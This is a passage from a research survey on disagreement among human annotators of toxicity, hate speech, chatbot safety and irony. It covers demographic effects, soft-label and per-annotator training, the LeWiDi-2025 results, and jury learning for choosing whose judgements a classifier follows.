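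In a second study, 173 workers rated 571 posts, and each post received ratings from two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black workers. Some people rated many more posts than others, so Sap and colleagues gave each annotator a separate baseline in the analysis to keep one strict, prolific annotator from making a whole group look strict. People with stronger racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts milder ratings, and conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

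### Judging whether a chatbot is safe

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. One part of the dataset has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India. For the other part, 123 US raters of varied age and ethnicity all judged the same 350 conversations, so differences between groups can't be due to differences in material. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for careless work.

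The raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rater's judgement counted as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes", and 33% of the judgements were unsafe. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. On 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority was "safe". The experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy while the crowd gave their own reactions.

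*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies enthusiastically. Of the 25 White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. The full pool of 104 raters was diverse enough that a majority called it unsafe. In a pool that was 80% White and 20% Black, the same rates would give only 43% of votes for "unsafe", so the gold label would be "safe". With so few raters, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 61 percentage points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it isn't typical.

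To look for patterns across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, Homan and colleagues used a multilevel model, which predicts each rating from a hidden score:

score = α + αᵢ + γⱼ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + ε

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | the general baseline |
| αᵢ | how strict rater i is |
| γⱼ | how unsafe conversation j seems to everyone |
| X₁ to Xₖ | the rater's groups, each 1 for members and 0 for others |
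| β₁ to βₖ | the effect of belonging to each group |
| ε | whatever is left over |

A group effect now has to appear in several people's baselines, so hundreds of ratings from one strict rater no longer count as hundreds of independent observations.

Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. East Asian women were less likely than East Asian men to call a conversation unsafe, while White and South Asian women were more likely to do so than men in the same groups. Adding these combinations to the model raised the share of variation explained by group traits and the round of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%, but the total explained, including by individual raters and conversations, stayed at 60.4%. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and one of its figure captions give opposite directions for the effect.

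In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) took a simpler approach to the same 350 conversations. They divided the agreement among members of a group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, by the members' agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffled the demographic details among the raters many times and checked how often a random group's ratio was as high.

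Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. White men had the highest ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with others, 1.26, with an alpha of 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with others. Asian women had the lowest, 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Only the ratio for White men remained significant in this dataset after a correction for the number of tests.

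The researchers also analysed offensiveness ratings that 4,309 people in 21 countries gave to 4,554 social media posts. Raters in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa agreed significantly more with people in their own region than with people elsewhere. But North Americans' agreement with each other was still low (alpha = 0.143), and only slightly higher than their agreement with people elsewhere (0.110).

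### Comparing raters with the people targeted

If a comment insults a particular group, developers may care most about whether that group's members find it toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in that study, members of some groups, such as LGBTQ people, tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic.

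A later survey that covered more groups, *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), found mostly the opposite. Its 828 paid US raters judged 6,822 posts about eight groups that are often targets of hate, with three members of the relevant group and three outsiders judging each post. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ones to posts about Asians. Raters were asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it mentioned, so outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions. The posts were machine-generated and may provoke different reactions from real insults.

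Members and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts. Some of this disagreement must be due to chance, because each panel had only three raters. If 30% of both groups would call a post toxic, two random panels of three would reach different majorities 34% of the time. Comparing two panels of members would show how much of the 27.5% is due to group membership. For particular groups, the differences consistently go in one direction, which is better evidence that membership matters, since chance would push ratings up as often as down.

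Suvarna and colleagues recommend using the members' labels as the gold standard. Existing toxicity detectors matched those labels only 63.6% of the time on average. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) similarly built a set of emotion labels for posts in African American Vernacular English using only community members' answers.

Members of a community also disagree among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing a slur that some people in their own community have reclaimed. Each rater saw 100 posts and answered several questions about each, including whether they would report it as hate speech. Across the questions, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level) was 0.06 for posts with the n-word, 0.15 for those with the f-word and 0.21 for those with the b-word.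 Telling raters to assume that the writer belonged to the community barely increased their agreement on what to report.

Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, so the study can't show how opinion divides in these communities. It does show that members of a community can disagree, even when they have similar professional backgrounds. A majority vote of three members can therefore hide a minority view within the community, just as a vote of the whole pool can hide the community's view.

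### Real differences that predict individuals poorly

Suppose 35% of one group and 20% of another find a comment toxic. A survey of a thousand people from each group would easily detect this difference. Yet the best guess of any one person's judgement is "not toxic" in both groups, so knowing the person's group does not change the prediction.

Knowing a rater's group helps more when most of one group calls a conversation unsafe and most of the other does not, as happened with the lynching conversation. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 Black and White raters would be right about 25 of them. Guessing "unsafe" for Black raters and "not unsafe" for White raters would be right about 32 of them and still wrong about a third.

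The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals behave like their group's average. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group averages help predict individuals, using 5,002 of the raters from Kumar and colleagues' survey. They trained a model to predict each person's labels from their other labels, then added their gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to random groups of the same relative sizes. For women, the F1 score was 62.2% without groups, 62.3% with real groups and 62.4% with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

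The researchers suggest that people's own labels already reflect any information their group traits would add. They used a small language model and tested one trait at a time, so combinations of traits might have done better. They also expect group traits to matter more for attacks on specific groups than for general toxicity. But Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found that demographic details barely improved predictions even for people whose labels the model had never seen.

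Other analyses also find small effects. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a study of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income and politics explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, and demographics and random error accounted for the other 8%. The strength of the effect depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that age strongly predicted ratings in Kumar and colleagues' data and judgements of doctor-patient conversations, but that demographics predicted little in DICES.

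Kumar and colleagues compared groups and individuals more directly. They looked for the threshold on an existing toxicity classifier that best separated the comments people wanted to see from those they didn't. One threshold for everybody gave an accuracy of 37%. Separate thresholds by age, the most useful trait, raised it to 44%, and personal thresholds raised it to 68%. The personal figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same small set of ratings. It also includes people who objected to nothing, for whom a threshold that removes almost nothing is automatically accurate.

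Group differences still matter for judging a system as a whole. In the earlier example, a platform that leaves the comment up displeases 35% of one group and 20% of the other. A developer who checks results by group would notice this difference, even though it does not help predict what any one user thinks.

### Who and what the surveys leave out

Kumar and colleagues warned workers, as ethics rules require, that the comments might hurt them or bring back bad experiences, so some of the people most affected by harassment may have chosen not to take part. Statistical adjustment can correct for having too few LGBTQ+ raters, but not for differences between the LGBTQ+ people who do such work and those who avoid it. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, note that crowd workers tend to be young, and that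 most of those in the United States are women, though women are underrepresented in most other countries.

Subgroups quickly become tiny. For the 350 DICES conversations, the results for White men and for Asian women come from nine raters each. Homan and colleagues had ten Indigenous raters, and their "other" category combined seven people, four of them Middle Eastern or North African.

The surveys mostly record quick reactions. Kumar and colleagues' participants spent a median of 13 minutes on the whole survey, were paid one dollar, and saw comments without the surrounding conversation. People who call a comment toxic don't always want it removed. Participants personally wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments rated at least "slightly toxic", and 30% of participants would never remove any comment from a platform.

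When each person labels an item only once, slips can also look like a difference between groups. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups sincerely find a comment toxic, but one group slips 5% of the time and the other 25%. The two groups hold the same opinions, but 23% of the first group's votes and 35% of the second's will be "toxic", by the formula from the repeat-labelling studies.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. Sap and colleagues' questionnaire on racist beliefs measures attitudes that may not carry over to other countries, and the researchers suggest studying caste in India, for example. The 21-country dataset covers more of the world, but about 530 raters represent all of sub-Saharan Africa. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets in African languages, relied on native speakers recruited and trained for the project because the usual crowdwork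 sites have so few speakers of those languages.

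## Experiments in predicting disagreement

A person's age or ethnicity is a poor guide to how they will label a particular comment. Their earlier labels may predict this better, and the comment's wording may also help, since some comments divide almost any group of readers. To test this, researchers train a model on some of the labels in a dataset, hide the rest and check how well the model predicts them. Some models predict the soft label, such as "40% toxic", and others predict each annotator's label.

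### Training on soft labels

Most classifiers learn by gradually reducing a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from their targets. In ordinary training, the target for comment B, which four of ten annotators called toxic, is its gold label, or 0% toxic. In soft-label training, it is 40%. Either way, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the target and q is the model's prediction. With more than two categories, the formula has one term for each.

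| Prediction for comment B | Loss with the gold label as target | Loss with the soft label as target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% toxic | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 40% toxic | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 70% toxic | 1.20 | 0.87 |

If the target is the gold label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 0%, so the model learns to be certain about a comment that readers disagreed on. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) calls this "false confidence". If the target is the soft label, the loss is lowest at 40%.

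A model can also learn the 40% from ordinary labels if they change during training. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote at random as each item's label at the start of every pass through the data. Comment B would then be labelled "toxic" in about 40% of passes. For a prediction of 10%, the average loss would be 0.4 × 2.303 + 0.6 × 0.105, or 0.98, the same as with the soft label. They compared the methods on the CIFAR-10H photographs.

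| Training labels | Accuracy | Cross-entropy with the annotators' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.7% | 0.73 |
| The same small doubt added to every label | 85.9% | 0.63 |
| Soft labels | 86.9% | 0.51 |
| One random vote per pass | 87.0% | 0.51 |

Soft labels improved the probabilities the model assigned more than its choice of answer. They also did better than adding the same amount of doubt to every photograph's label, so it helps to know which photographs divide people. With five votes per photograph, random votes gave a slightly lower loss than soft labels (0.56 against 0.59), but the researchers had too few runs to rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

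The benefit seems to grow with ambiguity. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on an ambiguous image dataset, beyond the gain from correcting its gold labels. They added less on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with reliable labels. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, report the largest gains on the tweets that annotators disagreed on most, though they describe these experiments as preliminary.

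Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, found that soft labels made little difference in a study of 28 emotions in Reddit comments. Three standard methods came slightly closer to the annotators' votes when trained on majority labels. Their own method came closest of all, with almost the same result for both kinds of label. But its confidence did not closely match how often it predicted the majority label. The average gap between the two was 0.19 with soft labels, compared with 0.06 for a simple model trained on majority labels. Adjusting the confidence after training improved one measure and worsened the other, so "well calibrated" can mean two different things on tasks like this.

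### One output per annotator

A soft label does not show which annotators objected. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of tweets about Brexit labelled by three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants were the ones who saw hate speech.

To predict individual answers, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave one model a separate output for each annotator. It works in four steps:

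1. BERT, a small language model, turns the text into 768 numbers, which are the same for every annotator.
2. Each annotator's own output layer weighs these numbers and gives the probability that this annotator would say "hate speech".
3. During training, the program adds up the losses for the annotators who labelled the text and ignores the others.
4. If the user needs a single answer, the program takes a majority vote of the predicted labels.

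Ann and Ben called comment E toxic and Cat did not, so training would push the outputs for Ann and Ben towards "toxic" and the output for Cat away from it. All three labels would also adjust the part of the model that the outputs share, so Ann's labels can improve the predictions for Cat.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, using labels from 18 annotators, about three per post.

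| Model | F1 against the majority label | F1 against individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
| A shared model with an output per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

The separate models probably did worst because some annotators had labelled few posts. The shared model predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label. However, the shared model's prediction was a vote of all 18 predicted answers, whereas the actual majority label came from the three or so people who saw the post. Without a score for the majority model on individual labels, we can't tell how much the separate outputs improved the predictions for individuals.

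The method needs many labels from each person. On a set of emotion labels from 82 annotators, it beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never used a particular label in the training data, so the model had no examples from which to learn when they would use it. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, the method beat the majority model on four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

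They also used the split between the 18 predicted answers to estimate how much people would disagree about a post. These estimates correlated with real disagreement at about 0.47, accounting for a little over a fifth of its variation. They were better than estimates based on the majority model's own confidence, but a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well.

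Grouping annotators who tend to agree provides more data for each output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that modelling such groups worked better than either using majority labels or training one model per annotator. However, a group's output can't represent a member who differs from the rest.

### Learned annotator representations

Another design describes each annotator by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the model learns along with everything else. Mokhberian and colleagues add it to a similar list for the text:

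g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a)

Here e(x) represents comment x, f(a) represents annotator a, and a final layer predicts a label from their sum. The numbers in f(a) start out random, and training adjusts them to predict the annotator's labels. An extra term in the loss uses pairs of annotators who gave the same comment different labels.

If the lists are added and the final layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the score is w·e(x) + w·f(a). The second term depends only on the person, so the model can predict that Cat is stricter or more lenient than Ann only by the same amount on every comment. It can't represent Cat as more tolerant than Ann of swearing and less tolerant of jokes about religion. Separate output layers can represent that difference because each has its own weights.

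*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) instead adds the annotator's embedding at the start of the model, where later layers can combine it with particular words. A second embedding summarises how the person tends to answer. Each label has its own list of numbers, and the model averages the lists for all the labels the person has given. During training, it leaves out the label it is trying to predict, which would give away the answer. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) reports that this design improved predictions on six of eight datasets. Jury learning, a method for choosing whose judgements count, also relies on a model of each annotator.

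A new annotator has no embedding and no output layer, which *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) calls the "cold-start problem". The paper models how each annotator labels items and explains those labels. Its two datasets each had only four annotators, all with a long record of labels.

### Prompting with an annotator's earlier labels

Large language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, which is known as in-context learning. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used this to imitate individual annotators. Their prompt describes the task, gives details such as the annotator's age and nationality, lists as many of the annotator's earlier labels as will fit, with any explanations the annotator gave, and ends with the new item. One such explanation was that two questions about a new employee's first day were poor paraphrases because they named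 different companies.

The model gives a probability for each possible answer, and the program uses these probabilities to pick one. For ratings, it picks the median, which minimizes the expected distance from the true answer. To predict a soft label, it averages the probabilities across the people who labelled the item.

Sorensen and Choi first trained the model, a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, on more than 40 other datasets in which answers vary. They then trained it on prompts built from the dataset they wanted to predict.

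Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, used a simpler version without extra training. They gave GPT-4o ten of each annotator's earlier labels, chosen in one of two ways. Choosing labels from items similar to the new one worked slightly better for yes/no questions about irony. For ratings of sarcasm, choosing labels in the proportions the annotator normally used worked slightly better.

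### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

Both systems took part in Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a competition in which teams predict varied labels on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, to which 15 teams submitted predictions.

| Dataset | Question | Items | Annotators | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Is this reply ironic? | 18,778 | 506 | yes or no |
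| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this reply? | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| Paraphrase detection | How close in meaning are these two questions? | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| VariErr NLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 500 | 4 | one or more of three labels |

Participants predicted the soft label of each item in one track and each annotator's own answer in the other. Earlier editions had scored soft labels by cross-entropy, but the organisers considered some of its properties counterintuitive. For example, a perfect prediction for comment B would have a cross-entropy of 0.67 rather than zero.

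For irony and NLI, they switched to the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each category. If a model predicts that 10% of people will call comment B toxic and 40% do, the distance is |0.1 − 0.4| + |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.6. With two categories, the distance is always twice the error in the predicted share.

The Manhattan distance ignores the order of the answers, so the organisers used the Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Two people rated the reply 1, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3.

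| Prediction | Manhattan distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses 4 | 2 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25 |
| Everyone chooses 6 | 2 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25 |

Both predictions are wrong about everyone, but the first is closer, and only the Wasserstein distance reflects this.

In the individual track, the score for irony and NLI was the share of wrong predictions. For the rating scales, it was the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's answer, divided by the length of the scale. Lower is better on all the measures below. The BERT-based system twinhter, which treats every pair of text and annotator as a separate training example, came third.

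| Track and dataset | Sorensen and Choi (1st) | Ignatev and colleagues (2nd) | twinhter (3rd) | Most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels, irony | .422 | .469 | .447 | .518 |
| Soft labels, sarcasm | .746 | .792 | .835 | 1.170 |
| Soft labels, paraphrase | 1.200 | 1.120 | .983 | 3.231 |
| Soft labels, NLI | .449 | .382 | .233 | .595 |
| Individual labels, irony | .289 | .300 | .319 | .316 |
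| Individual labels, sarcasm | .156 | .172 | .228 | .239 |
| Individual labels, paraphrase | .119 | .134 | .080 | .362 |
| Individual labels, NLI | .270 | .228 | .124 | .345 |

On irony, the winner got 28.9% of individual predictions wrong, while a program that always gave the most frequent answer would have got 31.6% wrong. No other team did significantly better than that program. The gain on sarcasm was larger, with predictions off by an average of about 0.8 points on the six-point scale instead of 1.2. The smaller twinhter system did best on the individual tracks for the two datasets in which the same four people had labelled every item and explained their labels, but those test sets had only 50 items each.

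A perfect score was unattainable. If the irony annotators changed their answers 25% of the time, as in the study that Xu and Jurgens cite, about 15% of answers would differ from the annotator's primary label, and even a model that knew every primary label would be wrong that often. Soft labels from few people are also unpredictable. Suppose 30% of all potential annotators would call a reply ironic. Among five chosen at random, roughly the number per item in this dataset, the share would differ from 30% by an average of 17 percentage points. The winner's Manhattan distance of .422 means that its predicted share was off by an average of 21 points.

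### Earlier labels, demographics and new people

Sorensen and Choi removed parts of their system one at a time to see what each contributed.

| Version of the system | Error on individual irony labels | Distance on individual sarcasm labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | .289 | .156 |
| Without demographic details | .295 | .156 |
| With one earlier label instead of many | .305 | .185 |
| Without training on the competition dataset | .316 | .191 |
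| Without either kind of extra training | .336 | .192 |

Demographic details added little once the model was given a person's labels for other items. Orlikowski and colleagues had found the same for models trained on people's own labels. For irony, the untrained model did worse than always giving the most frequent answer, even with about 16 earlier labels per person.

Another team used a smaller model that did not see earlier labels in a prompt. Information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions, but its error of .311 on irony was statistically no better than that from always predicting the most frequent answer. Predicting soft labels did not always require information about individual annotators, since a team that used none tied with Sorensen and Choi for first place on irony.

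The models reproduced some annotators' habits well. In the paraphrase data, one annotator often gave a 0 to unrelated questions that others rated below zero. Ignatev and colleagues found that their models also predicted 0s for that annotator, but not for two others who rarely gave them. The models were worse at predicting disagreement about texts that looked straightforward, and often predicted that everyone would agree. In one exchange, somebody recalled the days when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and the reply was "How old are you?" Most annotators found the reply ironic, but the first post gives no obvious reason to expect irony.

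Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition tested how well models predict familiar people's answers to new items. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that real applications will probably need to handle new people as well. The version with one earlier label doesn't test this either, because its training data included other labels from the same annotators.

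### Does reasoning help?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models predict disagreement better if they first consider how different people could read a text. The tests covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, and used models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which had been trained on problems such as mathematics and coding whose answers a program can check.

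On contested items, asking ordinary models to think step by step brought their predictions closer to the annotators' votes in 70% of comparisons. Reasoning models came closer than ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons, and making them think for longer rarely helped. The researchers read 40 of the answers. Those from reasoning models mostly concentrated on the guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while those from ordinary models took account of people's different backgrounds.

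On contested items, models almost always predicted the split in people's labels more accurately when asked what percentage of people would choose a label than when asked ten times for the most likely label. But asking repeatedly worked better for predicting the majority label.

Small models trained on thousands of human labels often predict disagreement better than the best language models do. For preferences between chatbot answers, however, the small models' estimates had almost no correlation with real disagreement (0.02 at most). The best language model reached 0.23, which is still weak.

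Ni and colleagues chose contested items, on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority. A program that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points on these items, whereas the language models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points across all datasets and styles of reasoning. The program would do badly on ordinary data, where most items are clear, so a test on contested items alone can favour a model that always predicts an even split.

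Language models may be better suited to predicting a group's average opinion than to predicting disagreement within it. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that under common conditions models can estimate this average better than human annotators, even those who belong to the group, partly because a model's estimates vary less than those of individual people. A model that estimates the average well may still be unable to predict which members will disagree.

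### Better on contested comments, worse on clear ones

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the training methods separately on contested and unanimous items. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled its comments as sexist or not, and they disagreed on 34% of them. When annotators saw some comments again in a later batch, they gave the same label 93% of the time, so accidental errors probably explain only a minority of the disagreements.

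The researchers trained two Arabic language models separately on majority labels, soft labels and individual labels. The versions trained on individual labels had one output per annotator, as in Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' design.

| Training labels | Macro-F1 against the majority label | Manhattan distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | .751 | .508 |
| Soft | .751 | .486 |
| Individual | .755 | .470 |

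Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two categories. Models trained on soft or individual labels came somewhat closer to the votes on average, but no closer to the majority label. Training on soft labels reduced their distance from the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but increased it on unanimous comments in six.

This can happen if soft labels make a model less certain about every comment without teaching it which ones divide people. Suppose its predicted probability of sexism rises from 5% to 15% for two comments. If one of three annotators called the first comment sexist, the distance between the prediction and the annotators' labels falls from 0.57 to 0.37. If nobody called the second one sexist, the distance rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

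None of the models could reliably pick out the contested comments. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the best model ranked the contested one as more disputed 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program that used only which words a comment contained reached about 60%. Marking every comment as contested scored at least as high on the F1 measure as the trained models in 13 of 16 cases.

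GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, had a Macro-F1 of .799 on the combined test set, compared with .771 for the better Arabic model trained on majority labels. Of GPT's errors, 71–86% were false alarms, many of them on comments giving religious advice. For example, it flagged a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women, although all three Egyptian annotators had labelled the comment not sexist. The Arabic models more often missed implicit sexism. Asking GPT how many of the three annotators would say "sexist" brought its predictions closer to the actual votes, but on most test sets it identified contested comments no better than the word-based program. Giving it eight earlier labels from each annotator reduced its errors in predicting individual answers for the Saudi and Egyptian data but increased them for the Moroccan data.

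### From a forecast to a decision

Predicted disagreement can help with a model's decisions even though, as Kang and Mussmann note, scores based on soft labels do not measure how good those decisions are. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest two ways to use it. A platform could send posts with divided predictions to human moderators. This depends on how many moderators the platform has, and they may be as divided as the annotators were. The platform could also flag posts that the model narrowly predicts to be acceptable, because many such posts in the study's data turned out to be hate speech. This would catch more hate speech but also remove more acceptable posts, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is.

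Predicting individual judgements can be enough when each person gets their own decision. If a model correctly predicts that Ann and Ben will find comment E toxic and Cat will not, a personal filter can hide it from Ann and Ben and show it to Cat. A platform that makes one decision for everyone still has to choose whose view to follow, even when annotators agree with one another. A perfect model would have predicted that none of the three Egyptians would call the hijab comment sexist, but a company whose rules forbid telling women what to wear would remove it anyway.

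## Letting practitioners choose whose judgement counts

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Jury Learning* that practitioners, the people who build or run a classifier, should openly choose whose judgement it follows, instead of leaving this to a majority vote of whoever labelled the data. The practitioner describes a jury, such as six women and six men, and the system predicts how that jury would judge each new comment. The jurors are simulations of people who labelled the training data.

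### How jury learning works

The system works like a film recommender, with annotators in place of viewers and comments in place of films. But nobody has rated a new comment yet, so the system also has to understand its text. It combines three kinds of information:

1. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, turns the comment into a list of numbers.
2. Each annotator has an embedding, here a learned list of 32 numbers.
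3. Each group the annotator belongs to, such as women or conservatives, also has a learned list.

A Deep & Cross Network, a recommender design, joins the lists and predicts the annotator's rating. Its "cross" layers multiply inputs together, so the effect of a swear word can depend on who is reading it. The group lists help when an annotator has labelled few comments, and the personal list lets a prediction differ from the group's usual view.

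Gordon and colleagues trained the model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity survey, using ratings from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). After two passes through the data, they froze the text model before it started to memorise the comments, then trained the other parts for eight more passes.

The practitioner fills twelve seats, the usual number on an American jury, using any traits the dataset records. A seat can combine traits, as in "Black LGBTQ+ woman", or go to a particular annotator. For each comment, the system then takes four steps:

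1. It randomly draws annotators who fit the seats.
2. It predicts their ratings and averages them. If the labels are categories, it takes a majority vote instead.
3. It repeats this with new draws, 100 times in the paper's evaluation.
4. It gives the median of these averages as the verdict, along with the share of juries that would have called the comment toxic.

This "median of means" keeps a few badly predicted jurors from changing the verdict. It does not help if the model is wrong about most members of a group in the same way.

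### One comment, two juries

Suppose a comment mocks a religion. The model predicts that religious annotators would give it an average toxicity rating of 2.0, and non-religious annotators 0.4. An average of 1 or more counts as toxic.

| Jury | Calculation | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 religious, 10 non-religious | (2 × 2.0 + 10 × 0.4) / 12 | 0.67 | not toxic |
| 6 religious, 6 non-religious | (6 × 2.0 + 6 × 0.4) / 12 | 1.20 | toxic |

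Members of each group differ, so the average changes from draw to draw. Five draws of the second jury might give 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7. The verdict would then be 1.2, and four of the five juries would call the comment toxic.

The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. In the first jury, three seats would have to change, because four religious jurors would give an average of 0.93 and five would give 1.07. When there are more groups, the system looks for the jury of twelve that reverses the verdict with the smallest sum of squared changes in each group's seats. Squaring makes taking one seat from each of three groups (1 + 1 + 1 = 3) count as a smaller change than taking three seats from one group (9).

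If each juror's rating is close to their group's average, the jury with five religious members calls the comment toxic even though seven of the twelve jurors do not, because averaging gives strong objections more weight than a yes/no vote would.

The jury can also change with the topic. In one of the paper's examples, six seats stay the same, and the other six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". Somebody still has to decide which groups a topic concerns and how many seats they should get.

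### How well the model imitates individuals

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 new comments with 24,545 ratings. The table gives the average distance between the predicted rating and the one the annotator gave.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard classifier, with one prediction for everybody | 0.90 |
| Jury model with group traits only | 0.81 |
| Full jury model | 0.61 |

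Most of the improvement came from information about individuals, which fits the earlier finding that demographic traits predict individual labels poorly. The standard classifier's error was much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The full model nearly closed this gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62.

They also treated as juries 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment. The jury model's predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier, but the jury model had an advantage because it was given the identities of the ten people who had rated each comment.

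*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* later tested the same jury-learning design with a newer text model, comparing it with other systems on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best systems but did much worse on Kumar and colleagues' data. The overlap between annotators in the training and test data was only 40% for that dataset, compared with at least 85% for the other four. The model had learned nothing about the annotators who appeared only in the test data, which may explain the poor result.

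### The juries that moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators, most of them from the chat platform Discord, to design a jury for an imaginary social network. Each moderator saw sample comments and filled the twelve seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out those of two moderators who had used the option "Other" to mean "anyone".

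In the training data, 74% of the annotators were White. On the moderators' juries, non-White jurors held about nine of the twelve seats, 2.9 times their share among the annotators, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times that among the annotators. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

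On average, 13.6% of classifications changed between toxic and not toxic when these juries replaced the standard classifier. Two annotators disagreed more often on the comments whose classification changed (46.4% of the time) than on the others (37.2%).

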